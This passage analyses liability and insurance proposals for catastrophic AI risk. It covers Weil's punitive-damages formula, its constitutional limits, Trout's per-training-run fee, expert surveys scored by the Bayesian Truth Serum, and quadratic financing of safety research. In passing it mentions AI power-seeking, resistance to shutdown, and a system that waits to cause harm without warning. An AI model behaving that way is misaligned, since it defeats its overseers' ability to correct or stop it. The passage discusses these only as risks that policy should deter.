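A jury would have to estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Weil proposes that evaluators consider each pathway to catastrophe separately. They would use some tests to estimate the chance that the system could follow that pathway, and others to estimate the chance that it would if it could.

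For example, evaluators might estimate a 10% chance that the system could help build a weapon and a 1% chance that it would if it could, for a combined probability of 0.1%. A second pathway might have chances of 5% and 2%, which also combine to 0.1%. If each catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, N would be $2 billion. Weil treats such a sum as a lower bound because evaluators will have missed some pathways. He suggests that they also look for broader signs of danger, such as power-seeking or resistance to shutdown.

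Trout expects courts' risk estimates to be improvised, to vary widely, and to omit much of the available information. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, at least implicitly, and that juries will make theirs after regulators do, once they can see how a system failed. This second reply is hard to reconcile with his rule that evaluators may use the near miss to decide which pathways to study, but must not raise their probabilities because of it, since the developer couldn't have known it would happen. The failure can still reveal something the developer should have noticed, but the rule makes the jury's advantage over a regulator smaller than Weil's reply implies.

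He also told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award. This doesn't hold when an award can exceed the developer's assets. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but juries award $200 billion one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. The average award is still $20 billion, but a developer with $100 billion in assets would pay only $10 billion on average.

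The estimates also become very sensitive to small differences in probability once they include human extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion harm. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore adds $80 billion to N, while a one-in-ten-million chance adds $8 billion. No current evaluation could distinguish between those two probabilities, yet a developer could save $72 billion by persuading a jury to accept the lower one. This strengthens Trout's objection that punitive damages would send developers a noisy signal and lead them to invest in lawyers.

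A fixed formula would leave less to argue about. In an interview, Weil discussed one from the economist Robin Hanson, which lists ways an AI system might be dangerous and increases punitive damages for each one that applies. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of its items are matters of degree. But he would welcome a simpler formula than his own if someone could find one that tracked the risk. A legislature could then require juries to use it.

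Basing N on what the developer knew would also bring back the incentive not to test, because a worrying result could raise the punitive damages by billions. Juries could weaken that incentive by asking what the developer should have known, but they would have to guess what the missing tests would have found.

### Two legal barriers

The first barrier is the requirement of malice or recklessness, which Weil compares to gross negligence. It is possible to meet in a case about software. Fathom's *The Tort Storm Has Arrived* describes a 2026 trial in which a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and had acted with malice towards a woman who said she became addicted to them as a child. But a developer that had followed industry custom and funded a respectable amount of research would probably not look reckless, so punitive damages would give it no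 reason to fund more.

The second barrier is constitutional. As *Constitutional Tort Reform* recounts, the US Supreme Court left open in 1989 whether due process limits the size of jury awards, and decided in BMW v. Gore (1996) that it does. In that case the court rejected $2 million in punitive damages on top of $4,000 in compensation. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003) it rejected $145 million on top of $1 million, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, whereas the ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1.

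Recent awards against technology companies are far below that. According to Fortune (2025), a jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages over a crash involving its Autopilot system, plus $43 million as its share of $129 million in compensation. The punitive damages were less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation. In the Los Angeles case, the jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages and $3 million in compensation, according to Moody's.

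A limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would shrink the awards and lead the developer to spend mostly on removing near misses instead of on research into catastrophes. At nine to one, the clinical trial participants could recover at most $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the uncapped $2 billion. If research then halved the catastrophic risk, the uncapped award would fall to $1 billion, but the capped award would still be $90 million, so the developer would save nothing. Each dollar of ordinary injury it prevented, however, would save it ten dollars, one in compensation and nine in punitive damages.

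Weil points out that some precedents support high ratios. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages in a dispute over oil and gas rights, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt is outside the clinical trial lawsuit.

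Trout adds that the proposal would be unprecedented and would change doctrine across all of tort law. Weil agrees that courts could hardly change punitive damages for AI alone, but he thinks the wider effects would be minor because regulation already displaces tort claims in many other fields with catastrophic risks. He also argues that his rule fits the economic purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter harm that compensation alone would not. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had argued for basing punitive damages on the chance that a defendant escapes paying, but Weil told AXRP that courts didn't follow them either.

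Even their simpler version would help with harms that victims could sue over but often don't. Where victims recover only 30% of their losses, punitive damages of about 2.3 times the compensation would make the developer pay for the whole harm. In the earlier comparison of two research programmes, this would raise the saving from the disaster programme from $15 million to $50 million, enough for the developer to fund it. A ratio of 2.3 to 1 is well within the constitutional limit, but the malice requirement would still be an obstacle.

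Weil expects that legislation will be necessary for uninsurable risks. A statute could drop the malice requirement, and by giving developers advance notice it might address some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fair notice. It should also change how courts value death, since in almost every state nobody can sue for what a lost life was worth to the person who died. Weil observes that existing law, applied with complete logic, would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes that if they consider banning or pausing advanced AI, making developers pay will look moderate by comparison.

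### A fee for each training run

As an alternative, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, for developers that train models above a certain size. A developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify it against disasters that private insurers won't cover. For the system with a 0.01% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $500 million. If the $20 million research programme halved the risk and the fee, the developer would save $250 million in fees. The fee wouldn't depend on a near miss or a jury, so the developer would owe it even for a system that waited to cause harm and gave no warning.

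Governments have indemnified industries before, but they set the fees crudely. In the American nuclear programme, Trout explains, the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. He wants fees based on risk. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey.

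Trout's proposal may not fully avoid the nuclear problem. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. His sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute x". Suppose four developers train models of the same size and risk, and one does research that halves its own model's risk. The average risk falls by an eighth, so each developer's fee falls by $62.5 million. The developer that did the research receives a quarter of the benefit, and its three rivals receive the rest. It would still fund the $20 million programme, but not a $100 million one, even though that would be worthwhile for society. Trout mentions individual fees elsewhere in the paper, and his scheme would need them to reward each developer for its own research.

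Weil's objection to taxing AI applies here. He told AXRP that a carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two models of equal size may differ greatly in danger. He wants to tax misalignment but doubts anyone can measure it before a system fails. Trout answers that experts and developers collectively know more than any agency, though someone has to get them to reveal it honestly.

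### Paying experts to be honest

If a model is never involved in a disaster, nobody can check whether an expert's estimate was right, so the government can't simply reward accuracy. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a certain disaster has more than a 0.01% chance of happening. Each expert answers yes or no and also predicts what share of the others will say yes. The government pays more to the experts whose answer turns out to be more common than predicted. If 40% say yes but the experts had typically predicted 20%, those who said yes get the larger payment. The government also pays experts for predicting the shares accurately.

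The method relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence of what other informed people think. Someone who thinks the risk is high therefore expects that opinion to be more common than others will predict. Her best chance of giving a surprisingly common answer is to say what she believes, but only if she expects enough of the others to be honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, because a low estimate cuts their fees. If a developer were one of 50 respondents and the fee followed the average answer, reporting no risk instead of 0.01% would lower a $500 million fee by 2%, or $10 million. The payment for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answer when setting its own fee. The developer would then have no direct reason to understate the risk, but it might exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also have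 independent experts heavily outnumber developers, which would limit the damage from either kind of lie.

Independent experts may be hard to find in a field where many have worked for a developer or received money from one. Alignment researchers who hope for grants from the fees would gain if everyone reported a higher risk. To prevent collusion, Trout would impose heavy fines on those who collude and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from running their own polls of experts beforehand, because the scoring works only if people base their predictions on their own opinions.

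The scoring rewards experts for reporting what they believe, so if most of them share a mistaken belief, the fee will reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Still, the survey's average would probably vary less than the verdicts of separate juries, and a developer would know its fee before it trained a model. The survey might also encourage developers to publish their research, since outside experts can't credit a safety technique they have never heard of.

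### Matching what developers give

Trout recommends using the fees to help pay for the research that would lower them. Each developer would still prefer its rivals to fund it, so he proposes quadratic financing, the matching scheme that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and each developer would contribute to whichever it liked. If four developers contribute c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ to a project, it receives a total of

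T = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + √c₄)²

If four developers each give $1 million, the square root of each contribution is 1,000. The roots add up to 4,000, and the square of that is 16 million. The project therefore receives $16 million, with $4 million from the developers and $12 million from public funds. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and no public money, because nobody else has shown that they value it.

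The formula gives each developer a reason to consider its rivals' benefit. When a developer adds a dollar, the total, T, rises by √T/√c dollars, where c is what that developer has already given. With four equal contributions, the rise is $4, so each developer keeps giving until an extra dollar of research is worth only 25 cents to itself. That dollar is then worth 25 cents to each of the four, or a dollar in total, which is the point where research should stop. The same result holds for unequal contributions because the fractions √c/√T always add to one.

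Under quadratic financing, the $120 million programme from the earlier example, which would save each of four developers $50 million, would need only $7.5 million from each, and public funds would supply the other $90 million. If one developer refused and the rest gave the same amounts, total funding would fall to $67.5 million and the programme would fail. The developer that refused would save $7.5 million but lose the $50 million benefit. However, the other three could still fully fund the programme by giving about $13.3 million each, far less than the $50 million each would save. A developer that expected them to do so might still refuse, so quadratic financing makes free-riding less harmful here but doesn't eliminate it.

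The scheme is easy to cheat. A developer that disguised a $4 million gift as four separate gifts of $1 million would attract $12 million of public money on its own. Trout calls for safeguards against such fraud, and these should be feasible when the government knows every frontier developer. Collusion would be harder to stop. If four developers each ran a project and gave $1 million to each of the four projects, every developer would spend $4 million and receive $16 million, perhaps for work it had already planned, and the public would pay $48 million in total.

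Trout thinks the projects would need little vetting, because developers would back whatever they expected to lower their fees. But if the experts surveyed overlooked some danger, research on it wouldn't lower anyone's fee, and developers would have no reason to contribute to it. Fees spent on research also couldn't be used to pay the victims of a disaster, so taxpayers would have to cover the indemnity.

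### A safety fund from punitive damages

Weil's article also suggests funding research by paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. A developer's incentive to be careful depends on how much it will have to pay, regardless of who receives the money. There is also little reason to give someone $20 million for $100,000 of harm. Some American states, including Iowa, already send part of certain punitive awards to public funds.

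If each clinical trial participant kept $1 million of the punitive damages, the fund would receive $1.9 billion, more than 50 times as much as the Alignment Project has raised. It could pay for broad research that developers neglect, including research on catastrophes that give no warning. But the money would arrive only after a near miss and a successful lawsuit, and if the threat of damages worked as Weil hopes, the fund might never receive any. Trout's fees would come in with every large training run, so they would suit research that takes years.

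The fund would also give both sides in a lawsuit a reason to settle. A participant who expected to keep $1 million of a $20 million award would accept $5 million before the trial. The developer would save $15 million on each participant, and the fund would get nothing. If all 100 settled for that amount, the developer would pay $500 million for a risk that the jury would have valued at $2 billion, and research that halved the risk would save it proportionately less. A legislature could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements or requiring a court to approve them, though the court would then have to estimate N without a trial.
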